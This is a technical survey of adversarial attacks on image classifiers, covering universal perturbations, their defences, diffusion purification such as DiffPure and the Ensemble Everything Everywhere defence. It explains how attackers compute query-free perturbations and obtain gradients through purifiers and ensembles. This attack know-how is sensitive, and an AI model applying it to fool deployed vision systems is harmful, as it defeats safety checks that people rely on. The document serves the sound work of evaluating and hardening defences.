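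## Universal perturbations and the defences against them

Unlike a reused adversarial image, which covers only one picture, a universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that causes errors on most images it is added to. The attacker computes it once and can then add it to each new image without querying the model or computing a gradient.

### Definition and algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions. If k(x) is the label that a network gives an image x, a perturbation v is universal when

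‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P[ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ

ξ is the perturbation bound, and the second condition sets the required fooling rate, the share of natural images whose label changes. With δ = 0.2, the perturbation must change at least 80% of labels. The fooling rate isn't quite an error rate, because it also counts images that the network had already labelled wrongly.

Their algorithm builds v from a set of training images:

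1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If the network already labels x + v differently from x, skip it.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that moves x + v across the decision boundary.
4. Add this change to v and project the result back inside the bound.
5. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling rate on them. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

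Suppose each image has two pixel values and the bound is 10 intensity levels. The first image needs a change of (6, 2), so v becomes (6, 2). The second keeps its label under this perturbation and needs a further (7, −1), which brings v to (13, 1). The projection cuts this to (10, 1), which may leave the second image just short of the boundary. The algorithm therefore checks both images again on the next pass, though it is not guaranteed to reach the target.

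Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet training images to compute perturbations with a bound of 10 levels, then tested them on 50,000 other images. The table gives each perturbation's fooling rate on the network used to compute it and the range of its fooling rates on the other five networks.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rate on the other five |
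|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The attack needs little data. With only 500 training images, or one for every two ImageNet classes, it changed GoogLeNet's labels on more than 30% of new images.

Random noise with an l2 size of 2,000, about 4% of a typical image's, fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images, while a universal perturbation of the same size fooled it on about 85%. If the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, no single perturbation could do much better than noise, which typically needs an l2 size of about 20,000 to fool the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images and looked for directions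 they shared. A random perturbation of size 2,000 built from the 100 main directions fooled the network on 38% of new images. The boundaries near different images evidently share a small set of directions in which the network is easily fooled, and the algorithm finds a particularly effective one among them.

### Attacks without queries or gradients

The transfer rates make universal perturbations useful to an attacker who has neither the target's weights nor query access. The attacker computes one on a public network and adds it to every image submitted to the target. Stateful detection should not flag these images, because they are different photographs that share only a faint pattern. The attacker does not need to see the images in advance. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) cites work in which a semi-transparent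 sticker on a camera added roughly the same perturbation to everything the camera recorded.

Mopuri, Garg and Babu's *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) creates a perturbation without training images. It adjusts the perturbation to make a network's internal activations as large as possible, which requires access to the network's weights. In 2019, Kenneth Co and others showed that an attacker may not need a network's gradients either. They used procedural noise, formula-generated patterns that computer-graphics programs use to draw textures such as marble or clouds. One type, Perlin noise, is controlled by a few settings such as its frequency. A single pattern could fool a network on up to 90% of a data set. An attacker with query access can tune these few settings much faster than 150,528 pixel values.

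*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary search instead. The search kept a population of 50 candidate perturbations and scored each by how often it made GoogLeNet misclassify a batch of 64 images, with a penalty for size. To produce each new generation, it mixed the pixel changes of the best candidates and occasionally replaced some at random. The batch changed every four generations so that the perturbation would not fit only one set of images. After 64 generations, or about 205,000 evaluations of the network, the resulting perturbation reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. It also reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9% and that of a vision transformer from 81.1% to 58.2%, although the search had used neither.

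These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the penalty discourages large perturbations but doesn't forbid them. The reported mean squared error of just under 50 allows an l2 size of up to about 2,700. The perturbation also did more damage to ResNet-50 than to GoogLeNet, the network it had evolved on. This may mean it works partly as ordinary noise, but Wang and colleagues give no result for random noise of the same size.

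### Why robustness to universal attacks is a weaker claim

Let S be the set of allowed perturbations, and let c(x, v) be 1 if the model labels x + v correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For any fixed v in S and any image x,

c(x, v) ≥ min over u in S of c(x, u)

because v is one of the perturbations that u can be. Averaging over the images and then choosing the most damaging v gives

min over v of E[ c(x, v) ] ≥ E[ min over u of c(x, u) ]

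Robust accuracy against universal attacks is always at least as high as robust accuracy against per-image attacks. Mummadi and colleagues prove the corresponding relation for the loss. Suppose there are ten images and ten perturbations, and each perturbation fools the model on only one image, a different one each time. Accuracy is then 90% against the best universal attack and 0% against an attacker who chooses a perturbation for each image.

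The difference in accuracy between universal and per-image attacks is large in practice. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, found that a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples kept 86.1% accuracy under a universal perturbation of 8 levels. Mądry and colleagues' model, which had nearly the same clean accuracy, fell to 44.04% under AutoAttack, which perturbs each image separately. The gap is wider for the guided denoiser, which had 0% accuracy when Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through it with a bound of 2 levels. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, computed a universal perturbation of 10 levels through a ResNet-152 version of the denoiser, which kept 68.9% accuracy.

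The inequality holds only when both attacks have the same bound. Universal attacks on ImageNet usually have a larger one, because a bound of 2 levels is often enough for a per-image attack. The inequality applies to true robustness, so it can be used to check measurements. If a universal attack lowers a model's accuracy more than a per-image attack does at the same bound, the per-image attack has missed adversarial examples.

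### Rectifying the image

To defend VGG-F against their own attack, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for it and fine-tuned the network on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. A new perturbation, computed for the fine-tuned network, still had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the procedure, the rate rose to 80.0%.

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, left the classifier unchanged and put a rectifier and a detector in front of it. The rectifier is a small network that takes in an image and returns a corrected version. Akhtar and colleagues trained it on clean and perturbed images so that the classifier would give the corrected version the same label as the clean original. Computing universal perturbations is slow, so they expanded 20 real ones to a set of 250 by combining them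 at random. The detector breaks the difference between the input image and its corrected version into wave patterns and uses their strengths to determine whether the input was perturbed. The classifier receives the corrected version only if the detector finds a perturbation. This spares most clean images from rectification, which could lower accuracy by 1–2%.

Their test set was half clean and half perturbed, and they divided accuracy on it by accuracy on clean images. With new perturbations of 10 levels, the defended GoogLeNet scored 96.4%, CaffeNet 95.2% and VGG-F 92.2%. These scores are high partly because half the images need no defence. In similar tests by Borkar and colleagues, GoogLeNet scored 69.1% with no defence. If the defended GoogLeNet lost no accuracy on the clean half, its score of 96.4% means it kept about 93% of its usual accuracy on the perturbed half.

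Akhtar and colleagues computed all these perturbations on the undefended networks. They acknowledged in a footnote that the rectifier and classifier together are differentiable, which allows stronger attacks if the rectifier isn't secret. But they argued that their detector would catch stronger perturbations more easily. Borkar and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for CaffeNet through the rectifier and classifier together. Its fooling rate was 87%, close to the 90% they reached without a defence. They appear to have left out the detector, so the argument about it is still untested.

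The rectifier also performed poorly against perturbations slightly stronger than those it was trained on. When Borkar and colleagues raised the bound from 10 to 15 levels, its score on CaffeNet fell from 93.6% to 60.3%, compared with 54.3% for the undefended network. Akhtar and colleagues had claimed robustness only up to 10 levels, but the steep drop suggests that the rectifier had learned to remove particular patterns.

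Borkar and colleagues designed a rival defence, which repairs selected activations inside the network instead of pixels. In their own tests on CaffeNet, after the defence was trained further on perturbations computed against it, an attacker with full knowledge of it reached a fooling rate of at most 42%.

### Training on shared perturbations

Adversarial training ordinarily computes a separate perturbation for every image. Mummadi and colleagues adapted it to defend against universal perturbations. Because computing a true universal perturbation at every training step would take too long, their shared adversarial training splits each batch into groups of s images and runs PGD on the average loss of each group, producing one perturbation per group. With a batch of 128 images and s = 64, the network trains on two perturbations instead of 128. This takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training.

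The same reasoning as in the inequality above puts the possible losses in order:

per-image loss ≥ loss with groups of 2 ≥ loss with groups of 4 ≥ … ≥ universal loss

So if PGD finds perturbations close to the worst ones, lowering any of these losses lowers an upper bound on the universal loss, and larger groups make that bound tighter.

Averaging the loss over several images causes a problem that per-image attacks don't have. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, PGD may increase the average more by making the network extremely wrong about one image than by changing the labels of many. Mummadi and colleagues cap each image's loss at −log 0.2, or about 1.6. Once the true label's probability falls below 20%, PGD can increase the average only through the other images.

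Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness as the smallest bound at which a universal perturbation made the network misclassify 75% of images. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 93.25% clean accuracy, this threshold was 14.9 levels. Shared adversarial training raised it to 22.7 levels with no loss of clean accuracy, or to 44.1 levels with clean accuracy of 90%. At the same clean accuracy, ordinary adversarial training gave a threshold about 5 levels lower than shared training. On 200 ImageNet classes, shared training raised the threshold from 8.4 to 25.6 levels, while clean accuracy fell from 77.57% to 72.74%. The perturbation was recomputed for each finished network, using 200 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10. An attack based on DeepFool ranked the CIFAR-10 defences in the same order.

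Training a network to resist universal perturbations may make it more vulnerable to per-image ones. In one test, a network labelled every pixel in street scenes, and the attacker tried to make it report a completely different scene. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, shared training raised the size of the universal perturbation needed from 62.5 levels to 111.7, but lowered the size of the per-image perturbation needed from 11 levels to 5.9. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that a per-image perturbation can weaken edges already in the picture, while a universal one can only add new structure. Shared training would then mostly teach the network to ignore added structure.

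Shafahi and colleagues reduce the computation by keeping one perturbation throughout training. At each batch, they update the network's weights on the perturbed images, then move the perturbation one step along the sign of the average gradient and project it back inside the bound. This takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training. They also have a version that takes less computation, which updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) explains that the order of the two updates should hardly matter because the perturbation doesn't depend on any particular image.

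Shafahi and colleagues computed a new universal perturbation for each finished CIFAR-10 network, with a bound of 8 levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial, one-step | 91.42% | 51.0% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Universal adversarial | 93.50% | 91.8% |

Universal training lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 8 points for PGD training, and protects better against this attack. Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation updated only one step per batch can keep up with the changing weights. The 91.8% result suggests that it kept up well enough on CIFAR-10, unless the attack used in the test was too weak.

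In 2021, Philipp Benz and others found that a universal perturbation harms some classes much more than others, which left networks trained against such perturbations unevenly robust across classes. Their class-wise version of universal adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each class. They reported better clean accuracy and robustness to universal perturbations than with the original method.

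### Democratic Training

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, wanted to repair a finished network without computing any universal perturbations. They turned each layer's outputs into probabilities with a softmax and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ p_k · log p_k

Entropy is high when many units contribute and low when a few dominate. Four equal probabilities give an entropy of 1.39, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Sun and colleagues found that targeted universal perturbations lowered the entropy, most clearly in the deepest layers. They concluded that a few strong features in the perturbation outweighed the content of the picture.

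Democratic Training takes clean images, no more than 5% of the training set, and perturbs each within a bound of 10 levels to minimise the entropy of a late layer. It then fine-tunes the network to label both the clean and the low-entropy images correctly, so that no small group of features can decide the label alone.

The defence reduced the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations across seven networks from 79.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy on the perturbed images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, and clean accuracy fell by about 2 points. The defence was less effective against untargeted perturbations, which still changed 30.0% of labels on average and 55.9% for VGG19. This fits the proposed explanation, since untargeted perturbations did not clearly lower the entropy in VGG19.

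Sun and colleagues also report that Democratic Training beat adversarial training, but they gave the PGD-based versions the same small data set and number of attack steps as Democratic Training. TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, kept 81.6% accuracy on perturbed images, well above Democratic Training, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 percentage points.

All the results for Democratic Training so far used perturbations made for the original networks. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues recomputed the perturbations for six of the repaired networks, using the same attack and settings. The new perturbations had an average success rate of 23.6%, compared with 2.6% for the old ones on the same six networks. For the ShuffleNet network, the rate rose from 1.8% to 40.9%. This is still far below the 81.3% measured before the repair, so Democratic Training provides some protection,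 but much less than the headline figure suggests.

They tried another attack, meant to get around the defence by keeping the entropy from falling, and it succeeded less than 1% of the time. However, they computed these perturbations on the original networks too, so they tested only whether an entropy-aware attack transfers to the repaired network. An attacker who knew the defence would optimise the same objective on the repaired network.

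### Recomputing the perturbation

The old and new results for Democratic Training differ because a perturbation made on the undefended network tests only whether the attack transfers to the defended one. It can't exploit weaknesses that the defence introduced, and it may rely on ones that the defence has removed.

Recomputing the perturbation through the defence fixes this only if the gradients are usable. A universal attack averages gradients over many images, so if masking has made the gradient zero on every image, the average is also zero and the perturbation never grows. If the gradients are only noisy, averaging can help, for the same reason EOT does. An evaluator should therefore run both tests. For Democratic Training, the recomputed perturbations were stronger than the old ones on all six networks, so this comparison shows no sign of masking.

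Even with good gradients, the choice of attack matters. On Shafahi and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network, plain gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 42.56%, while three other optimisers reduced it to between 13% and 14%. Sun and colleagues' main attack succeeded more often than a PGD-based one on the original ResNet-50 (71.4% against 59.4%), but less often on the repaired network (11.5% against 16.5%). Procedural noise and evolved perturbations would be a useful extra test because masking can't weaken them, but Wang and colleagues tested theirs only on undefended networks.

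| Defence and test | Loss of clean accuracy | Perturbation made on the undefended network | Perturbation recomputed for the defence | Who recomputed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, VGG-F | slight | not given | 76.2% fooling rate | Its designers |
| Rectifier, CaffeNet | 1–2% if it rectifies every image | 95.2% of clean accuracy on a half-perturbed set, with the detector | 87% fooling rate, apparently without the detector | Borkar and colleagues |
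| Shared adversarial training, 200 ImageNet classes | 4.8 points | not given | 75% errors at 25.6 levels, up from 8.4 | Its designers |
| Universal adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 points | not given | 91.8% accuracy | Its designers |
| Democratic Training, six networks | about 2 points | 2.6% targeted success | 23.6% targeted success | Its designers |

Outsiders have recomputed perturbations for at least three of the defences built specifically against universal attacks, and none did well. The three were the rectifier, fine-tuning, and a defence by Julien Perolat and others that keeps adding new universal perturbations to its training set as the network changes. Mummadi and colleagues tested the last two on CIFAR-10, and both gave a worse combination of robustness and clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. All the testers were promoting rival defences. Borkar and colleagues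 also wanted to compare their defence with shared adversarial training, but they found no public implementation and had to use its designers' reported accuracy of 72.7%. Shared adversarial training, universal adversarial training, its class-wise version and Democratic Training seem not to have had an independent adaptive test. Sun and colleagues have released their code for Democratic Training, so outsiders can at least run one on that defence.

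## Diffusion purification and multi-resolution ensembles

Outside researchers have not yet attacked most defences against universal perturbations, but several groups have attacked DiffPure, which Weili Nie and others introduced in 2022. Like PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, DiffPure uses a generative model to clean each image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Its computation is so long that researchers took about two years to find reliable ways of differentiating through it. In that time, its measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255 fell from about 71% to about 46%.

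### How DiffPure cleans an image

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove Gaussian noise from pictures. Training turns a clean image x₀ into a noisy one:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · n

Here n is random noise, and a_t falls from almost 1 at step t = 1 to almost 0 at t = 1,000. The network learns to predict n from x_t. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of the 1,000 steps. DiffPure joins this process partway:

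1. Add as much noise to the input as the formula gives for step 100.
2. Remove the noise in 100 small steps, each of which also adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

The noise is meant to overwhelm the perturbation so that the denoiser restores the image without it. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, describe the amount of noise as a compromise, since too much destroys the content and too little leaves the perturbation in place. With the usual settings, the noise at step 100 has a standard deviation of about 43 intensity levels, more than five times the perturbation bound of 8.

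The perturbation may still survive. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels shifts the image by an l2 distance of 1.7, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.17 in any one direction. Noisy copies of the clean and altered images therefore hardly overlap, and the denoiser may restore them differently. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of DiffPure's weakness to this difference, because the diffusion model was trained only on noisy versions of clean images.

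### Getting a gradient through the purifier

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) identify three obstacles for an attacker who wants DiffPure's gradient. Each of DiffPure's 100 steps runs a network with tens of layers, so the gradient has to pass through thousands of layers and may vanish or explode. Ordinary backpropagation also stores every layer's intermediate values, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. With 16 images at a time, a straightforward implementation could not handle even 30 steps on the graphics card they used. Finally, the purifier draws fresh noise on every run, which changes the gradient.

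DiffPure treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation, which lets it avoid the memory problem with the adjoint method. This method solves a second equation backwards, from the purified image to the input, and recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but Lee and Kim point out that in practice the result depends on how well a numerical solver performs.

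A small example shows how an adjoint solver can return the wrong gradient. Suppose a continuous process lowers x at a rate of x², and the defence approximates it with one large step, replacing x with x − 0.5x². If x starts at 1, it ends at 0.5. The derivative of this step is 1 − x, which is 0 at the starting point. An adjoint solver that takes one step back from the end evaluates the same derivative at x = 0.5 and gets 0.5. That is close to the continuous process's true derivative of 0.44, but the attacker needs the derivative of the step the defence actually takes. DiffPure's steps are much smaller, but small errors can build up over 100 of them.

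Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process" that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, making the chain short enough for ordinary backpropagation. They computed adversarial examples on the shortened purifier and tested them on the full one.

Kang and colleagues kept all the steps but processed them one at a time:

1. Run the whole purification and store only the image after each step.
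2. Rebuild the calculation of the last step from its stored input, and pass the gradient back through it.
3. Free that memory and do the same for the step before, continuing back to the input.

Memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps. Any such method has to reuse the original random noise when it rebuilds a step, or the gradient will belong to a different run. Kang and colleagues also gave the attack a second objective, which pushes the partly cleaned images away from the noisy images at the same steps. This objective's gradient can take a shorter path through the network, so it is less likely to vanish.

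### From 71% to 46%

All results in the table are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity bound of 8/255. Each range covers two sizes of the same type of classifier.

| Evaluation | Attack and gradient | Samples averaged | Test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint | – | 512 | 70.6–71.3% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, adjoint | 20 | 512 | 74.4% |
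| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, surrogate process | 20 | 512 | 46.8% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | DiffAttack, step by step | several | probably 64 | 45.3–46.9% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | PGD, 200 steps, full gradient | 20 | 512 | 45.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | PGD, 20 steps | 1 | 1,024 | 69.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | PGD, 20 steps | 10 | 1,024 | 56.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | PGD, 200 steps | 20 | 1,024 | 48.9% |

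Lee and Kim's two results come from the same attack with different gradients, so the adjoint method alone accounts for the gap of more than 27 points between them. The last three rows, from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), show the effect of averaging gradients. With 20 attack steps, averaging ten gradients instead of using one lowered accuracy by 13 points.

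Liu and colleagues used the first 1,024 test images, while the groups that used 512 images drew them at random. The DiffAttack figures for this defence are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test set of 64 images and a sampling error of about 12 points either way. The lowest results, between 45% and 49%, are therefore too close to rank the attacks.

Li and colleagues used plain PGD with the full gradient and got almost the same result as DiffAttack, so DiffAttack's extra objective may have mattered less than the gradient. Averaging 40 samples instead of 20 left accuracy at 45.6%, and doubling the number of steps left it at 46.2%, so their attack had apparently reached its limit.

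AutoAttack was a poor choice for testing diffusion purification and other randomised defences. Even when Lee and Kim ran it with better gradients, it left the model with 63.6% accuracy, 17 points more than PGD did. Because a randomised defence may mislabel an image once by chance, Kang and colleagues keep attacking images after the model has mislabelled them.

Even 46% may be too high. *DiffBreak*, by Andre Kassis and others, reports that earlier attack code computed wrong gradients for diffusion purifiers. If this also applies to the 2024 code, more steps and samples would have repeated the error. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that the DiffBreak attack limits LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, rather than the largest change to a pixel. Its success rates therefore can't be compared directly with the figures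 in the table.

### What the purifier contributes

The long chain of denoising steps did more to obstruct attackers than to protect the classifier. Li and colleagues replaced the 100 steps with a single step of DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise while denoising. Clean accuracy rose slightly to 91.8%, and robust accuracy fell by only about 4 points to 41.4%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that two diffusion purifiers built like DiffPure rely mainly on randomness and are weak at removing perturbations. Both lost most of their robustness when the attacker knew the weights and the exact noise the purifier would draw. One used DDIM, so it added noise only at the start, and knowing that noise was enough to break it. The other also drew noise while denoising, and it kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew both sets of draws.

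This account of how the defence works is convincing, but it doesn't mean the remaining accuracy is illusory. An attacker who can't predict the noise has to find one perturbation that works on most draws, which is harder than finding one for a known draw. The protection depends on keeping the random seed secret, though.

DiffPure does have an advantage over adversarial training when the attacker uses a different kind of perturbation from the one used in training. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results from Li and colleagues. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to an image's pixel values.

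| Defence | Clean accuracy | l-infinity, 8/255 | l1, 12 | l2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure, five DDIM steps | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The adversarial training used only l-infinity perturbations, and the resulting network was far more robust than either purifier against those but far less robust against the other two kinds. ADBM, the defence Li and colleagues designed, fine-tunes the diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial images back into clean ones. In their own tests, its gains over DiffPure were modest.

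### Why BPDA with the identity is weak here

Before these evaluations, many researchers treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack on purifiers of this kind. Lee and Kim compared BPDA with attacks that differentiate through the purifier or a shortened version of it. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at a perturbation bound of 8/255.

| Purifier | BPDA | Gradient through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
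| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP, which also uses the input to guide denoising | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP, which uses a related generative model | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO, which uses no diffusion model | 47.2% | 0% |

BPDA with the identity assumes that the purifier passes every small change in the input through unchanged. A diffusion purifier removes some changes and keeps others. Suppose the classifier's loss rises by 5 for each unit of a fine texture and by 2 for each unit of a broad shape, and the purifier keeps 2% of the texture and half of the shape. For each unit added to the input, the loss then rises by 0.1 for the texture and by 1 for the shape, so the attacker should add the shape. BPDA still uses 5 and 2, so it favours the texture. Each pixel can move in only one direction, so most pixels move to build the texture, and the purifier removes almost all of it.

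Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation. They found that blurring and JPEG compression leave a clean picture nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes that the identity doesn't capture. The size of these changes is only indirect evidence, because BPDA needs a good approximation of the purifier's derivative rather than its output. A purifier that brightened every pixel by 20 levels would change the picture a lot, but the identity would still give exactly the right gradient. The gap between the two columns is stronger evidence that the identity approximates the purifier's derivative poorly. An accuracy of 81.5% under BPDA is therefore weak evidence of DiffPure's robustness.

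Gradient-free attacks are no better as a check. On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues measured 83.4% accuracy under SPSA and 82.8% under Square Attack. Both are higher than the 70.6% from the original adjoint attack, so the usual comparison of black-box and white-box results would not have revealed that the adjoint figure was more than 20 points too high.

Li and colleagues also argue that purifiers do particularly well against realistic black-box attackers. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, DiffPure's accuracy fell only from 93.9% to between 91.5% and 93.0% under three query attacks and a transfer attack. But they computed the transferred examples on an undefended network, so the examples were not optimised to survive purification.

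Wang and colleagues used a substitute that included a purifier, a low-compute DDIM model with three denoising steps. They attacked ImageNet photographs at a bound of 4/255. PGD examples computed on the classifier alone fooled DiffPure on 6.0% of images, hardly more than the 4.8% it mislabelled without an attack. Examples computed through the DDIM purifier fooled it on 63.6%, and they fooled four other diffusion purifiers on 58.0% to 91.2%. BPDA on the same substitute fooled DiffPure on only 15.8%. However, the substitute and the targets all used the same classifier, so the attacker lacked only the purifier's weights. An attacker who also lacked the classifier's weights would probably do less well.

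### Compression that redraws the picture

*Keep It Real*, by Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), tests purifiers that compress an image with a neural network and then reconstruct it. Some are trained for realism, meaning their reconstructions are meant to look like natural photographs. If compression discards the exact texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic model generates plausible leaves. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each of five compressors purifying its input, under a ten-step PGD attack with a bound of 4/255.

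| Compressor | Clean | PGD with the defence's own gradient | BPDA with the identity | BPDA with a trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC, a realistic counterpart | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |

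Hyperprior masks its gradients. PGD didn't lower its accuracy at all, and replacing the gradient with random numbers gave almost the same result. An attack using gradients from a second network, trained to imitate the compressor, lowered accuracy to 1%.

High-realism CRDR kept 35.9% accuracy under the strongest of these three attacks, while no other compressor in the table kept more than 16.3% under its own strongest. Räber and colleagues say that CRDR's advantage does not come from gradient masking. Attacking it with its own gradient worked better than using either stand-in. When they raised the bound to 16/255 and ran 400 steps, its accuracy fell to 1.3%, so the attack could evidently follow the gradient. They also measured how much the loss varied around an image and found that realism did not increase the variation. The loss still varied about six times as much as the bare classifier's,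 and they accept that both versions of CRDR may mask their gradients to some degree.

The number of attack steps is a larger problem. In a test on 5,000 images at 4/255, high-realism CRDR's accuracy fell from 36.1% after ten steps to 19.2% after 400, while the low-realism version's fell from 16.2% to 7.7%. The main results use ten-step attacks, so they make the defence look nearly twice as robust as it was under the 400-step attack. Realism still helped in the longer attack, although part of the remaining gap between the two versions comes from the realistic version's higher clean accuracy. Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of 11 leading RobustBench models, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

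### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that gives the classifier several copies of an image at different resolutions. To make each copy, it shrinks the image, adds noise, enlarges it to the original size and adds noise again. The published code also randomly shifts the copies and changes their contrast and colours. One network processes all the copies in a single pass. The defence needs neither a purifier nor adversarial training.

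The defence then takes predictions from several layers of that network instead of only the last one. A small classifier attached to each chosen layer produces a logit for every class. A rule called CrossMax combines them:

1. In each layer, subtract the highest logit, so that the layer's favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract its highest score in any layer.
3. Give each class its third-highest score across the layers.

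Suppose four layers give "cat" and "dog" the logits in this table, and an attacker has pushed the fourth layer to an extreme value.

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Cat after steps 1 and 2 | Dog after steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 0 |

Averaging the original logits would give "dog" the higher score, 14.5 to 3.75. Under CrossMax, a single layer can't determine the result. The third-highest scores are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so the label stays "cat".

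Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, both at a bound of 8/255, and higher figures with adversarial training. They also showed that unbounded attacks on the network, starting from a blank image, produced recognisable pictures, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Adversarially trained networks often behave this way. The pictures also suggested that attackers could follow this network's gradient, at least over large distances.

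### Taking the ensemble apart

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking in the defence. When they plotted the loss around an image, the surface was full of spikes. Holding the defence's random choices fixed made the surface much smoother, and averaging over many draws revealed its broad shape.

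They also ran a test that Roland Zimmermann and others had devised to check attacks. The evaluator replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every test image has an adversarial example within the bound, then runs the original attack on the modified network. A sound attack should succeed every time, but the attack used to evaluate the defence succeeded on only 60% of images. A failed attack usually leaves open whether an adversarial example exists, but in this test the evaluator knows that one does.

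CrossMax was one source of the trouble. In the example, raising the fourth layer's "dog" logit from 50 to 60 doesn't change the result, so no gradient passes through that layer. The score for "dog" comes from layer 1 alone, and after a small change to the image it may come from another layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average so that every layer contributed to the gradient, then attacked that version and transferred the results to the real defence.

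The defence was trained with its official code and tested on 100 images, with each evaluation run ten times. The table gives average accuracy as the attack gets stronger.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
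| The same with more averaging, more steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The CIFAR-10 starting point is 61.8% rather than 72% because the larger models that reached 72% were not public. The adversarially trained models were not public either, so the attack doesn't test the strongest results that Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed. With only 100 images, the final figures could be off by 6 or 7 points, but that is small compared with the fall of about 50 points on CIFAR-10.

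Recognisable perturbations turned out to be poor evidence of robustness. Some successful attacks produced them, for example when turning a cat into a dog, while others looked like meaningless noise. Robust networks often have interpretable gradients, but networks that aren't robust can have them too. ME-Net, which deletes and reconstructs pixels, was an earlier example.

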